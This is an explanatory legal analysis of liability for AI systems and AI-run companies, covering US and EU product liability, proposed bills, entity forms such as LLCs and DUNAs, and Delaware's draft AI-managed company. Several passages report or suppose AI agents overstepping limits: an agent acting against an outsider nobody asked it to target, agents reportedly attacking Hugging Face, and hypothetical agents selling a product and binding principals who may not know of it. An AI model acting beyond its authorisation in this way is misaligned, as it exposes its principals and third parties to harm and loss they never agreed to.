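American law is unsettled on whether software counts as a product, because the standard definition focuses on tangible goods. The newsletter Hyperdimensional describes an implicit "liability wall" around software, based partly on its intangibility and partly on contracts in which customers accept it as is. Courts have still let some claims proceed. After a fatal car crash, a federal appeals court let parents sue Snap over a feature that displayed a user's speed. In 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed product claims against Character.AI over the design of its chatbot app.

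Proving a defect is harder still. In many states, a claimant alleging a design defect has to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk at an acceptable cost. One bug does not prove that, since human programmers write bugs too. The customers might do better with evidence that the model failed at this kind of work far more often than its competitors, or that the developer knew of a weakness and did not warn users. The developer would respond that it warned users to check the output.

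The developer could also argue that it did not make the booking tool. Unless the finished tool calls the model while it runs, the model is more like a machine in the factory than a part of the product. On that reasoning, the manufacturers are Ana's firm and Ben, because they put the tool on sale.

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive counts software, including AI systems, as a product. It applies to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026, and a 1985 directive still covers older ones. The claimant must still prove defect, damage and causation, but a court can order a manufacturer to disclose evidence. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume a defect or a causal link that the claimant has shown to be likely. Courts must also consider a product's ability to keep learning after its release, under an article that Blycha and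 colleagues cite. A manufacturer cannot avoid liability on the ground that a defect appeared later if the defect came from software or updates under the manufacturer's control.

The directive would do little for most of the booking tool's customers. Only individuals can claim, and only for death or injury, damage to property they do not use exclusively for work, or loss of data they do not use professionally. A hotel that lost reservations could not claim under it. A family whose photographs the tool deleted from a phone could have a claim against the sellers or, if the model itself was defective, possibly against its developer.

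In 2022, the European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive for claims based on fault. It would have let courts presume in some cases that a defendant's fault had caused an AI system's output, the point the customers would find hardest to prove. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025, so a business that loses money in Europe has to rely on national contract and negligence law.

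A developer can also be liable in negligence. The UK taskforce thinks a developer is unlikely to be liable when a bad actor misuses its system, unless the system was obviously dangerous or the developer failed to use its power to prevent the misuse. According to Pinsent Masons, the more general-purpose the AI, the more extreme the circumstances would have to be for the developer to be liable. But nobody misused the model in the booking project. The flaw came from ordinary work on a lawful task, so the developer would have to argue instead that it couldn't have foreseen errors of this kind.

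### The bills before Congress

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the former White House adviser David Sacks argue that existing liability law would work better than new rules for AI, Eastland reports. Several members of Congress would rather change the liability law itself. None of their proposals is in force:

- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*.
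- The AI LEAD Act would apply product liability to AI systems, including claims for defective design and failure to warn, in the Senate Judiciary Committee's summary.
- The CLAIM Act, a draft from Representative Lori Trahan, would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*.
- A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make both the operators and the developers of AI agents liable, in civil and criminal law, for hacking incidents, according to Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*.

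The SAFE AI Act would suit a case like the Medicare breach, in which an AI agent did something to an outsider that nobody had asked for. It fits the booking tool less well, because customers chose to buy the tool and a coding mistake is not obviously an action "against" anyone. Whether the bill covered such a case would largely depend on its final wording. Jacobs describes the bill as "a floor – not a ceiling" in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), so it would not replace stronger state law, and California could keep AB 316.

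Under the AI LEAD Act, a deployer may be held liable in place of a developer that is insolvent or beyond the court's reach, and can then seek repayment, as Leake Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* describes. But in the booking project, the missing party is a deployer, the wallet holder. If the developer of the wallet holder's model were also out of reach, the rule would shift liability to the wallet holder, whom nobody can find.

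### Several defendants and one flaw

Without a partnership, the customers could try to show that the principals took part in a joint wrong. American courts generally require a common plan to do something wrongful, or knowing and substantial help with someone else's wrong. The three AI agents had a plan, but selling a booking tool is lawful. The plan would have been wrongful if they had agreed to conceal a flaw until the sales came in. Even then, the customers would need to attribute the agents' messages to their principals, and a principal who never read the messages would deny knowing about any wrong.

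It is often easier to show that each defendant was separately careless and that their carelessness combined. The proof depends on how the flaw arose.

If Ana's agent and Ben's agent each wrote code that failed only when combined with the other's, the loss would not have happened without both contributions. The customers can therefore meet the ordinary test of causation against both principals, provided that both were negligent.

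If one AI agent wrote the flaw but nobody knows which one, the customers might rely on *Summers v. Tice* (1948). Two hunters in California had carelessly fired toward the same man, who could not prove whose shot hit his eye. The court required each hunter to prove that his own shot had not done so. The customers would need to show that all the principals were careless. The rule also works best when everyone who might have caused the harm is in court, and Ben would object that the missing wallet holder's agent may well have written the flaw.

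A third possibility is that many small faults together caused the harm. English law sometimes accepts that a defendant "materially contributed" to a single harm even if the contribution was neither necessary nor sufficient on its own. Mishcon de Reya reports that the UK taskforce sees no reason in principle why courts could not apply this to AI.

The shared model complicates all three situations. If one agent missed the other's mistake because of the model's blind spots, a court might blame Ben and Ana's firm for relying on that check, or the developer if it knew of the weakness and didn't disclose it. Mukherjee and Chang's causal graph could help a judge avoid counting one error in the model as two independent failures, but it doesn't include a formula for setting the percentages.

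### Splitting the $2 million

Suppose the principals are not partners, all were negligent, and the court puts 40 percent of the fault on Ana's firm, 30 percent on Ben and 30 percent on the wallet holder. Under proportionate liability, unlike joint and several liability, each defendant owes only its own share. The table assumes the wallet holder never appears, the other two can pay, and they divide the missing share in proportion to their fault.

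| | Share of fault | Share of $2 million | Final cost under joint and several liability | Final cost under proportionate liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's firm | 40% | $800,000 | $1,142,857 | $800,000 |
| Ben | 30% | $600,000 | $857,143 | $600,000 |
| Wallet holder | 30% | $600,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Customers | None | None | $0 | $600,000 |

The missing $600,000 falls on the other defendants under one rule and on the customers under the other. The wallet holder may still own part of the treasury. If a court treated a third of it as the holder's and let the customers seize that $100,000, the missing amount would drop to $500,000.

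Ben probably can't pay $600,000. If he has only $50,000, Ana's firm pays $1.95 million under joint and several liability. Under proportionate liability, the firm pays $800,000, and the customers don't recover $1.15 million of their losses.

If the developer is also 20 percent at fault, the other shares fall in proportion, to 32 percent for Ana's firm and 24 percent each for Ben and the wallet holder. With Ben still limited to $50,000, proportionate liability gives the customers $1.09 million: $640,000 from Ana's firm, $50,000 from Ben and $400,000 from the developer. Under joint and several liability, they could collect the whole $2 million from the developer, although it was the least at fault. A model state bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026), a group that campaigns on AI risk, would authorize joint and several liability along the whole value chain of a frontier model. That rule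 would help customers a lot when a deployer is missing, but developers have an obvious reason to oppose it.

A deployer who pays compensation may have a claim against the developer. *New tech old law part 2* (Bishop and Richards-Gaskin, 2026) gives the English example of a hospital trust that compensates a patient and then claims part of the money from the AI developer under a 1978 statute. Ben could try the same against his model's developer, but he accepted its terms of service, which may cap what he can recover. The AI LEAD Act would make such a cap unenforceable if it were unreasonable.

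The customers' own conduct can also reduce the total they recover. The UK taskforce's examples of contributory negligence include a user who fails to step in when errors first emerge. A hotel that noticed double bookings in the first week but kept using the tool for a month would probably recover less, whichever rule applies to the defendants.

Which rule applies depends on where the customers sue. California keeps joint and several liability for financial losses, and England applies it when several defendants cause the same damage. The EU directive also makes liable parties answer for the full amount. Florida generally uses proportionate shares in negligence cases, and Australian states do the same when carelessness causes purely financial loss. Texas normally makes a defendant pay the full amount only if its share of the fault exceeds 50 percent, and neither Ana's firm nor Ben has that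 large a share here.

Proving a partnership therefore helps the customers more in Florida than in California, where separate wrongdoers can already owe the full amount. If Ben has only $50,000, that proof would cost Ana's firm up to $1.15 million in Florida.

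## Choosing an existing legal form

The three principals could each face a $1.7 million debt because the AI agents started selling before anyone registered a company. A registered entity could have owned the tool, taken the customers' money and owed the $2 million itself. Several existing legal forms can do this for a project that AI agents run.

### Ordinary LLCs and DAO LLCs

An ordinary limited liability company (LLC) is the simplest choice. Its owners, called members, sign an operating agreement, a contract that sets out who makes decisions and who gets paid. One member is enough in most states, and a member can be a company. The agreement can leave almost every decision to a manager and require that manager to follow a computer program. Corporations face stricter rules. Delaware, for example, requires every director to be a human being. BizReport's *How To File The Articles Of Organization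 In Ohio* puts the cost of forming an LLC in Ohio at $99 and says no annual report is required.

A DAO LLC is an LLC whose founders have told the state that blockchain software helps to run it. Wyoming created the form in 2021, Tennessee followed in 2022, and Utah passed its own DAO statute in 2023. In Wyoming, the company's name must include a label such as "DAO LLC", and the founders must give the state a public identifier for the company's smart contracts, the blockchain programs that carry out its rules. A group called CityDAO used the form to buy land in Wyoming. *DAO Model Law* (2021) instead proposed recognizing DAOs without requiring them to register.

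The table compares these two forms with three others that DAOs use.

| Form | Who has to take part | Who is protected from its debts | Can members take profits? | Filing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LLC | At least one member, human or company | Members and managers | Yes | Registration, an agent to receive lawsuits and, in many states, annual reports |
| DAO LLC | The same | The same | Yes | The same, plus the DAO label and smart-contract identifier |
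| DUNA | At least 100 members, human or company | Members and administrators | Not while it operates, apart from reasonable pay for work | No registration; an optional $5 filing names an agent to receive lawsuits |
| Cayman foundation company | Directors and a licensed local secretary; it can operate without members | Directors and any members | No, but it can support named beneficiaries | Registration in the Cayman Islands |
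| Purpose trust | A trustee, and someone who can enforce the purpose | Those who funded it, if they leave control to the trustee | No, the money has to serve the purpose | Often no public registration |

An AI agent cannot be a member, director or trustee in any of these legal forms, because each position requires a legal person. A company can often fill the position instead of a human, but that company needs people of its own.

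### The DUNA and its hundred members

Wyoming designed the decentralized unincorporated nonprofit association (DUNA) for large DAOs. The Wyoming Legislature's *Wyoming Decentralized Unincorporated Nonprofit Association Act* (2024) requires a DUNA to have at least 100 members who have joined by mutual consent for a common nonprofit purpose and have chosen to use this legal form. Like the law on other nonprofit associations, it shields members from the association's debts, and it extends that protection to administrators.

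The act's definition of a "person" covers individuals, corporations and other legal entities, but not software. A hundred wallets don't prove that there are a hundred members, because one person or AI agent may control dozens of them. The association also doesn't have to keep a list of members, so it might struggle to prove that it qualified. Falling below 100 members later is less serious. Under the Wyoming Legislature's *Enrolled Act No. 21, Senate* (2026), a DUNA that does so becomes an ordinary nonprofit association if it meets the requirements for one and its own rules don't provide otherwise. The Wyoming Legislature's *Wyoming Unincorporated Nonprofit Association Act* requires only two members, but they too need a nonprofit purpose.

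Software can do much of the governing of a DUNA. The 2024 act counts smart contracts and "consensus formation algorithms" among an association's governing principles. The lawyer Byrne (2024) calls this "sweeping, revolutionary language" in *The Wyoming Decentralized Unincorporated Nonprofit Association Act, Section-by-Section*, and reads the act as allowing a DUNA to adopt the rule that "the smart contract is the contract". A DUNA doesn't need an administrator, but any administrator it appoints must be a person.

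Like other nonprofit associations, a DUNA has to keep its profits for its nonprofit purpose, but it may pay members reasonable amounts, including for voting. When it closes, any property left after it pays its debts can go to the members, unless other law or the association's rules require otherwise.

In September 2025, the token holders of Uniswap, a large cryptocurrency trading protocol, voted to adopt the form. They also set aside money for past taxes and legal defense, since adopting a new form doesn't cancel old debts. P2P Foundation's *Decentralized Unincorporated Nonprofit Association Act* quotes Miles Jennings and David Kerr, who promoted the Wyoming law, as arguing that treating a DAO as a general partnership would be "catastrophic for DAO members". Jennings worked for Andreessen Horowitz, which was then a defendant in the Lido case and had an obvious interest in avoiding that treatment.

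### Offshore foundations and trusts

A Cayman Islands foundation company can have no owners. Its directors follow its written purposes, and a supervisor can check that they do. This suits a DAO that wants an entity to sign contracts and hold property without giving anyone shares. The DAO behind the Ethereum Name Service, which gives blockchain addresses readable names, uses one. The form is usually much more expensive than an Ohio LLC because the foundation must pay a licensed local secretary every year.

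A foundation protects people only from debts it takes on itself. Arbitrum DAO has a Cayman foundation, yet court papers in the 2026 dispute over the frozen cryptocurrency still described the DAO as a general partnership. If token holders keep making the important decisions outside the foundation, a claimant can argue that they run a second, unregistered organization.

A trust is not a legal person, so the trustee owns the property and signs contracts in its own name. Creditors normally sue the trustee, who can then recover the cost from the trust's assets. A purpose trust has an aim instead of beneficiaries. The community around dYdX, another trading protocol, used one in Guernsey for its grants program. An AI agent could recommend who should get the grants, but the trustee would answer for following a bad recommendation.

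### Bayern's company without members

All of these forms leave people or companies in charge, at least on paper. The law professor Bayern (2014) proposed a way to remove them. He suggested that an LLC with no members would be a useful legal structure for software that already operates autonomously. One person could set it up in four steps:

1. She forms an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. She adopts an operating agreement that binds the company to the decisions of a particular program.
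3. She gives the company money and connects the program to its accounts.
4. She resigns, which leaves the company with no members and nobody with the power to change the agreement.

The LLC remains the legal person, and the program has no rights of its own. But a program that decides how the company spends its money and whom it sues gets most of the practical benefits of personhood. A ban like Utah's might not prevent this, because the state would be recognizing an LLC rather than an AI.

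The last step is open to objection because, under the uniform LLC act that many states have adopted, a company dissolves after 90 consecutive days without a member. Bayern treats this as a default rule that the operating agreement can change. But an operating agreement is an agreement of the members, and it is hard to see why a court should keep enforcing it once the company has no members.

Bayern also described a version that avoids leaving a company without members. The founder forms two LLCs with the same operating agreement, makes each a member of the other, and then resigns from both. Each LLC still has the other as a member, so the 90-day rule never applies. This version is more plausible under the wording of the statutes, though a judge might well refuse to treat two companies that own each other as a real substitute for an owner.

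Bayern (2019) responds to such doubts by arguing that software can be just as free in a company with members as in one without. The company could have one human member whose contract forbids her to change anything, or thousands who can act only if they all agree. He has a point about control, but a court can still find and question a member who can't change the agreement, and a company with no members has no such person.

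Delaware's Secretary of State, Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, raised a more practical objection in 2025. She told the state's AI commission that agentic AI might raise money or buy companies but probably could not start an LLC, because of the "human touches" in Delaware's rules (GovTech, *Delaware AI Commission Approves Creating Agentic AI Sandbox*). The objection does not apply to Bayern's plan, because a human forms the company and then leaves. In 2026, Patibanda-Sanchez co-wrote an article in Fortune in favor of the AIC, the proposed company with an AI agent as its manager.

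### LoPucki's warning

In *Algorithmic Entities*, LoPucki (2018) accepts that Bayern's plan works but considers it dangerous. He argues that companies with no human controller would prosper first and most in crime, because software has no body to imprison and no fear of death. He gives the example of a program that matches assassins with customers through an anonymous LLC and launders its fees through shell companies. A company would give such a program an identity, letting it trade with people who don't know that they are dealing with software.

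He doubts that any one government could stop this. He writes that algorithms can lawfully control most kinds of entity in most countries, and that a company can quickly move to another jurisdiction if its home state tightens the rules. American states also compete for the fees that new companies bring. Bayern relies on similar mobility to argue that autonomous companies will persist. Under the internal affairs doctrine, courts generally apply the law of the state where a company was formed to questions about how it is run, so permission in one state largely carries over to the others.

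LoPucki's most practical point is that American states often don't know who controls the companies they register. Brensing (2026), in *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI*, thinks later laws requiring companies to report their true owners have partly addressed this. But in March 2025 the US Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States from the federal reporting requirement, so the concern remains strong there.

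The warning is less convincing about how much a company adds to the risk. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face didn't need one, and a program that holds cryptocurrency can already pay people without one. A company may even help someone the program has harmed, since an LLC has an agent who accepts lawsuits and may have a bank account that a court can freeze. The customers in the worked case would probably rather have an LLC behind the third wallet than only a wallet address. That advantage disappears if the program can empty the account and form another company the same day.

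Brensing proposes a compromise that uses existing company law. AI systems would run operating companies, each with a limited purpose, under a holding company that humans control. He says a pilot with limited companies in the European Union is under development. The holding company is supposed to provide ultimate human liability, but being the parent company would not by itself make it liable. It would need to give a written guarantee and have enough money to honor it.

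### Manfred and its Ohio company

In May 2026 ClawBank, which sells financial services for AI agents, announced that its AI agent Manfred had founded a company. Manfred reportedly formed a US company, obtained an employer identification number (the IRS's tax number for businesses) and held an insured bank account and a crypto wallet. Unchained attributes these details to CoinDesk and the claim of a "first" to ClawBank. JBizNews identifies the company in ClawBank's announcement as Aineko LLC, registered in Ohio, and repeats ClawBank's claim that nobody had directly instructed Manfred to form it. Claw Times (2026) goes further and states that "the LLC belongs to the agent itself."

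A registration in Ohio can't establish that. It shows that a company exists, but Ohio doesn't require the founding document to list the members. None of these accounts quotes an operating agreement or names a member. A member has to be a legal person, so the owner is presumably a human or another company.

The tax number also suggests that a person was responsible for the filing. The IRS's *Responsible parties and nominees* requires an applicant to name a responsible party, who "must be a person, not an entity", and to give that person's taxpayer number. The State of Connecticut's *IRS Information* adds that an individual with authority to bind the company must sign the form. Either Aineko's application named a human being, or it broke the rules. FinCEN's *CDD Rule FAQs* explains that banks must also identify the people who own or control a company customer. Manfred may have filled in every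 form without help, but that would not make it the company's owner.

Rentier Digital's blog post *An AI Just Got a Bank Account* (2026) reports that ClawBank's founder, Justice Conder, signed as the LLC's "legal guarantor" and would answer for its broken contracts and its torts. The post doesn't quote the guarantee, and the other accounts don't mention one, although Claw Times writes that a human has to co-sign the initial filing. An LLC doesn't need a guarantor to exist. If Conder did sign a guarantee, his liability under it depends on its wording and on whom he promised to pay. For example, a guarantee to the bank would not help a customer the company had injured.

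Ohio may restrict such arrangements. *Ohio House Bill 469*, a commentary on the bill of the same name, discusses a proposal to deny AI systems legal personhood and bar them from serving as company officers or managers. A human manager who approved whatever Manfred recommended would probably still comply with such a law.

Companies like Aineko do solve one problem from the booking project, which was working out whom a chat message bound. Unchained also reports that two ClawBank agents, each with its own company, negotiated and signed a contract for a logo after Conder gave them a single goal, to "find another legal entity, and buy or sell something". If a dispute arose, the two registered companies would be the parties in court.

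### How wrappers fail

A legal wrapper protects its owners only if it is the party that did the business. The founders of bZx and Lido had companies, but those companies did not cover the whole of either DAO. For the booking tool, an LLC would need to own the code and the treasury and appear as the seller on every invoice. If receipts named "Ben's Booking Tool", customers could argue that they had dealt with Ben.

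Timing matters just as much. Suppose Ana's lawyer registers an LLC after the first complaints, when copies already sold have caused $1.2 million of the losses, and copies the LLC sells later cause the other $800,000. The LLC can protect its members only from the $800,000. The partners remain personally liable for the $1.2 million, and their existing creditors can still reach the treasury after it moves into the new company. Under Wyoming's DUNA act, a merger likewise doesn't affect any personal liability for debts from before the merger.

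Even a company formed in time can fail to protect its owner if a court pierces the veil. California courts generally ask whether the owner and the company were really separate, and whether it would be unjust to treat them as if they were. Mixing personal and company funds is classic evidence that they weren't separate. An AI agent with keys to several wallets could easily pay Ben's personal software bill from the company treasury because that wallet had the lowest fees, and do so two hundred times before anyone looked. The records would then look as though Ben had treated the company's money as his own, even though he hadn't meant to.

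Thin capital is another common argument for piercing the veil. The booking project started with $60,000 and caused a loss more than 33 times as large. Courts rarely find that sufficient on its own, and they tend to be less sympathetic to customers who chose to deal with a small company than to strangers it injured. The argument is much stronger if the owners took money out when they could see claims coming. If the LLC paid each member $80,000 after the first double bookings, the customers could try to recover those payments without piercing the veil. A DUNA doesn't avoid these problems, because the Wyoming act keeps ordinary principles of law and equity in force unless a specific provision displaces them.

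Limited liability also doesn't protect people from liability for their own carelessness. If Ben personally deployed the AI agent that wrote the flaw and never checked its work, the customers can sue him for negligence even if an LLC sold the tool. He would be safer if the LLC held the agent's accounts and gave it instructions, making the company the deployer. Even then, the customers could claim that he supervised the agent badly, although the economic loss rule might defeat that claim.

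### The booking tool in an LLC

For Ana's firm and Ben, an ordinary LLC formed before the first sale would have been the best choice. They could not have used a DUNA, because they had three principals at most and wanted to make money for themselves. A foundation could have held the tool, but it would have cost more and made it harder for them to take the profits. A DAO LLC would have given them the same protection as an ordinary one, with extra paperwork.

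With a properly run LLC, the customers would have received the $300,000 treasury. Ana's firm and Ben would each have lost the $20,000 they put in and their $80,000 share of the gain, but would not have owed the remaining $1.7 million as owners. Forming the LLC in Ohio would have cost $99 to file, plus a lawyer's fee for the operating agreement. Ana's firm and Ben would also have had to settle who the third member was. If the wallet holder had refused to be identified, they could have returned the holder's $20,000 and started with $40,000.

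The AI agents might have done most of the paperwork. *AI Agents Can Now Form Your Company* (Arvanaghi, 2026) announces a service from the financial company Meow that lets an AI agent form an LLC and open a bank account in one conversation. Ana could have told her agent to use such a service before accepting any money, and to stop and ask her when a form required a human.

That works only if someone knows there is a project. Ben may not have known, so he needed protection in place before he switched on his AI agent. *The Legal Landscape for DAOs*, by the lawyers Matsumura and Hopkins, suggests that token holders consider holding their tokens through a limited liability structure, and this would suit Ben too. For another $99, he could have formed a one-member LLC, put $20,000 into it, and made it the only owner of the agent's accounts and wallet. If the agent then inadvertently entered a partnership,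 the LLC would be the partner. It could owe the full $1.7 million and go bankrupt without Ben losing his house.

The customers would still be $1.7 million short. A large hotel might have anticipated this and asked Ben for a personal guarantee before it signed up, as banks often do with small companies. If he gave one, he would owe that hotel whatever he had promised, and the LLC would protect him only from the other customers.

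## Judging proposals for companies run by AI

Every legal form that Ana's lawyer could use today needs a human or a company in each official position, even if an AI agent makes all the decisions. Three proposals would relax or remove that requirement. Delaware officials want to test a company whose legally recognized manager is an AI agent. Argentina's president wants to allow companies that need no humans. Three scholars have designed a company that humans own and groups of AIs run.

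The same six questions help to compare proposals for companies run by AI: who owns the company, who manages it, how much capital it must hold, whom the law shields from its debts, who can shut it down, and how a victim collects damages.

### Delaware's Artificial Intelligence Company

The Artificial Intelligence Company (AIC) grew out of plans for a "regulatory sandbox", a supervised trial in which approved firms may do things that ordinary rules prevent. The Delaware Artificial Intelligence Commission (2025) reported that a subcommittee was working on the framework in 2025. The result is a 36-page draft bill dated June 2, 2026, the Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026).

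An AIC has exactly one member. In the trial, that member must be an entity formed in Delaware, so Ben could not apply in his own name. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026) write in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* that the member can be a person or an entity. That matches the draft's definition of a member but not its rules for entering the trial.

One AIC can't be the member of another, and an AIC that loses its member must dissolve. These rules block the simple versions of both of Bayern's routes to an ownerless company. Two AICs might still satisfy the wording if each owned an ordinary LLC that was the other's member. But state officials would have to approve both AICs, and they would probably ask which humans were behind them.

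The member appoints an AI agent as manager. The statute makes the manager an agent of the AIC, whereas the *Restatement* treats programs only as instruments. The manager must keep a signed record of every action it takes, and the operating agreement must summarize the manager's structure, abilities and training. If the AIC has no manager, the member must run the business and appoint a new manager within 30 days.

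A committee chaired by the Secretary of State decides which firms may take part. Its ten voting members include the Attorney General and the Chief Justice of Delaware's Supreme Court, or their delegates. Applicants can request exemptions from particular state laws and licensing rules, but criminal and consumer protection laws still apply. Two members of the AI commission told Spotlight Delaware that they could not predict which exemptions firms would want.

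The trial may exclude individual customers. An AIC can test its business only with a "counterparty", which the draft defines as an entity, and individuals are not entities. Read literally, the draft would let an AIC sell the booking tool to a hotel company but not to a guesthouse owner who trades in her own name. It would also prevent a shop like Andon Market from serving walk-in customers.

The sandbox would last 30 months, and each firm would have up to 24 months for its test. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez say this will give legislators a full record for deciding what to do next, but legislators might have to extend the act before they see the committee's final report. The act expires 36 months after enactment, while the sandbox may take six months to open and the committee has another six months after the last test to publish the report.

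### How much money an AIC must hold

The draft requires the member to keep the AIC "adequately capitalized", which means that the AIC meets all five of these conditions:

- It can continue as a going concern.
- It has enough capital for the kind of business it does.
- It can pay its debts as they fall due.
- Its total assets exceed its liabilities plus a minimum capital amount. Liabilities include contingent ones, such as a lawsuit it may lose.
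- Its cash and cash equivalents at least equal the minimum capital amount.

The Secretary of State sets the minimum, and the draft gives no figure or formula for it. A firm that controls machinery could cause much more harm than one that designs logos, so a single figure for every AIC would be too high for some and far too low for others. Spotlight Delaware asked the principal drafter, the corporate lawyer John Mark Zeberkiewicz, whether an AIC could run a small nuclear power plant. He said "fair enough" and added that he didn't believe a company would do that. The second condition would let a court demand more capital for a dangerous business, but only after someone had brought a case.

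A firm that keeps its money on a blockchain could fail the fifth condition. The draft defines cash as money, currency or a balance in a deposit account, and cash equivalents as certain short-term securities. Cryptocurrency in a wallet doesn't obviously fit either definition.

### When the member has to pay

Under section 81-303, the AIC alone owes its debts, and the member is not liable for them merely by being the member. Victims often try to hold owners liable by arguing that the company was only the owner's instrument or acted as the owner's agent. Under this section, neither argument is enough if the AIC was adequately capitalized at the time of the act or omission in question.

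The member of an adequately capitalized AIC is still liable if it used the AIC for fraud or a willful violation of law. It is also liable if it caused or allowed business that it knew, or should have known, was outside the AIC's statement of purpose, which is the description of the business in the AIC's founding certificate.

"Willful" is unusually broad here. It covers a violation by someone who should have known that the law prohibited that kind of conduct, so some careless behavior may qualify. The draft also leaves the member liable under other law for its own conduct, so a member that negligently chose an unsuitable AI agent could still face an ordinary negligence claim.

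Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez write that the shield doesn't protect a member that fails to capitalize the company, but the wording of section 81-303 is less favorable to victims. Inadequate capital only restores two arguments, that the AIC was the member's instrument or that it was the member's agent, and the victim still has to persuade a court of one of them.

The rules on contributions could help victims much more. Section 81-402 requires the member to add money "as necessary to keep the AIC adequately capitalized", and section 81-403 lets the AIC's creditors enforce that duty. Since the capital test counts liabilities, if a claim against the AIC were large enough, the member would have to add the money to cover it. On that reading, the member of an AIC has less protection than the owner of an ordinary LLC.

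A member would reply that section 81-303 rules out liability for the AIC's debts "by way of contribution or otherwise", and that an unlimited duty to add money would defeat the purpose of the liability shield. A judge might reconcile the two sections by requiring the member to restore only the minimum capital amount. The draft doesn't settle the conflict, though how it is resolved could determine who bears most of a large loss.

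### What the AI agent knows, and who can sue

Section 81-103 addresses a problem from the *Quoine* case, where the court looked to a programmer's knowledge. The draft presumes that the AI agent and the AIC know any fact that the agent possesses, retains or can derive from its structure, abilities and training. It also presumes that the agent intended its acts and any consequences an ordinarily prudent person would have foreseen.

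Suppose the AI agent told a hotel that the booking tool had no known faults, but the agent could have found the flaw by checking its own code. The AIC would have to rebut the presumption that it knew the statement was false, which would help the hotel considerably in a misrepresentation claim. The presumption does not extend to the member, so the hotel would need other evidence that the member knew of the flaw.

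A capable AI agent can derive a very large number of facts, and the draft doesn't specify how much effort the presumption assumes. An AIC could therefore be presumed to know every bug that its model might have found with unlimited time. Everyone except the member, including customers, is also presumed to know what is in the AIC's public filings, whether or not they have read them.

The public announcement and the draft differ on lawsuits. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez write that an AIC can sue and be sued "at the agent's direction", and Zeberkiewicz also described AI agents filing and defending lawsuits. But under section 81-702 of the draft, only the member may start and maintain a lawsuit in the AIC's name to enforce its rights. Because the AI agent manages the company, it might direct the company's defense in a lawsuit, but it couldn't sue a customer over an unpaid invoice unless the member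 agreed.

This restriction would stop an AI agent from flooding the courts with claims. It also means that if the member fails to contribute the required capital, only the member can sue in the AIC's name. Creditors have their own right to enforce the contribution, but they can use it only if they find out about the shortfall.

### Shutting an AIC down and collecting from it

The member can dissolve the AIC at any time. The Secretary of State can suspend or revoke a firm's place in the trial and order the AIC dissolved, on grounds that include harm to the interests of Delaware or its residents. The firm can appeal to the committee but can't appeal the committee's decision to a court. A creditor, the Secretary or the Attorney General can also ask the Court of Chancery, Delaware's business court, to dissolve an AIC for inadequate capital or unlawful activity.

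Dissolving a company does not by itself stop its software, so applicants must swear that they have the technical and operational ability to terminate the AI agent.

A victim would at least know where to send a lawsuit, because the AIC needs a registered agent, a firm that accepts legal papers for it, with a Delaware office and a human officer or manager generally present during business hours. The member must keep records of the test for at least two years after it leaves the trial. But Quinn points out that Delaware's freedom of information law would exempt many records sent to state regulators, so a victim would normally have to get them from the AIC through a lawsuit.

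Counterparties have to sue in the Court of Chancery, which sits without a jury. They accept this by dealing with the AIC after it has given them the required disclosures, which also tell them about the shield and that the test is temporary. A traveler who lost a room because of the booking tool would not have received these disclosures, and it is less clear where she would have to sue.

### The dispute over the Delaware plan

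Legislators could take up the bill when they return in January 2027, according to WHYY's *Legal experts question who’s liable as Delaware pursues AI-run companies idea*. The bill needs the votes of three-fifths of the elected members of each chamber because it imposes a tax of $1,000 a year on each AIC.

On October 26, 2026, James Comer, who chairs the House Oversight Committee, wrote to Delaware's governor as part of an inquiry into the plan, asking for documents about safety assessments and the industry's involvement. TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026) reports that he warned the inquiry could lead to federal legislation restricting state AI initiatives. The governor's office said it was reviewing the letter.

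The question about industry involvement is fair. John Nay runs Norm Ai, a company that builds law and regulation into AI systems, and he and the Secretary of State write in their article that Norm Ai leads the public-private partnership developing the framework for industry. The Next Web's *Delaware wants to give AI agents their own legal identity* notes that one of them would run the program and the other founded the firm building it. Companies that have to prove their AI agents follow the law might well buy Norm Ai's products. WHYY asked the state whether it was paying Norm Ai and what written agreements the two had, but the Department of State declined to answer.

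Delaware has a financial interest too. Company taxes and fees already supply about a third of its revenue, and Patibanda-Sanchez has said that a new type of entity would be "a huge benefit" to state revenues. If Delaware earns money from each new AIC, it has some reason to set the capital requirement low.

David Hoffman, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, called the plan "a solution in search of a problem" and worried about "outsourcing liability". His first point has some merit, because a Delaware LLC can already follow an AI agent's decisions and protect its owners. The AIC adds a capital test, a log and a state power to shut the company down, which help victims more than owners. Zeberkiewicz told Spotlight Delaware that the liability shield is the incentive to join. If an ordinary LLC offers a similar shield with fewer duties, the trial may attract mainly firms that want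 the regulatory exemptions or the publicity.

On the second point, Patibanda-Sanchez replied that the state is "not trying to shield liability" but trying to define who bears it when something goes wrong. TechSpot reports that Andrew Baker of the University of California, Berkeley, still finds the shield excessively generous and its justification underdeveloped. The law professor Ann Lipton has the opposite concern, that the AIC might not give owners the intended protection, according to Jenkins (2026) in *Alternative Entities*. Both criticisms are plausible because sections 81-303 and 81-403 conflict, so a judge could read the draft either way.

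Christopher Bruner, of the University of Georgia, told WHYY that Delaware has "no overarching regulatory plan" for the fallout from such companies. The sponsors can point to the capital requirement and the shutdown powers. They also argue that if autonomous businesses have no accountable way to operate in the United States, they will move offshore and onto anonymous infrastructure that no court can reach. A voluntary trial does little to prevent this, because an operator who wants to avoid the courts won't apply. It could still let honest firms prove to customers that an AI agent is backed by money and a responsible party.

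### Argentina's company without people

According to Mentat's *The human-optional corporation*, Argentina's president, Javier Milei, proposed a "non-human corporation" in a Financial Times article. AI agents or robots would run it, and it would not need a human shareholder, owner or director. An Argentine bill from May 2026 uses the name "Automated Companies".

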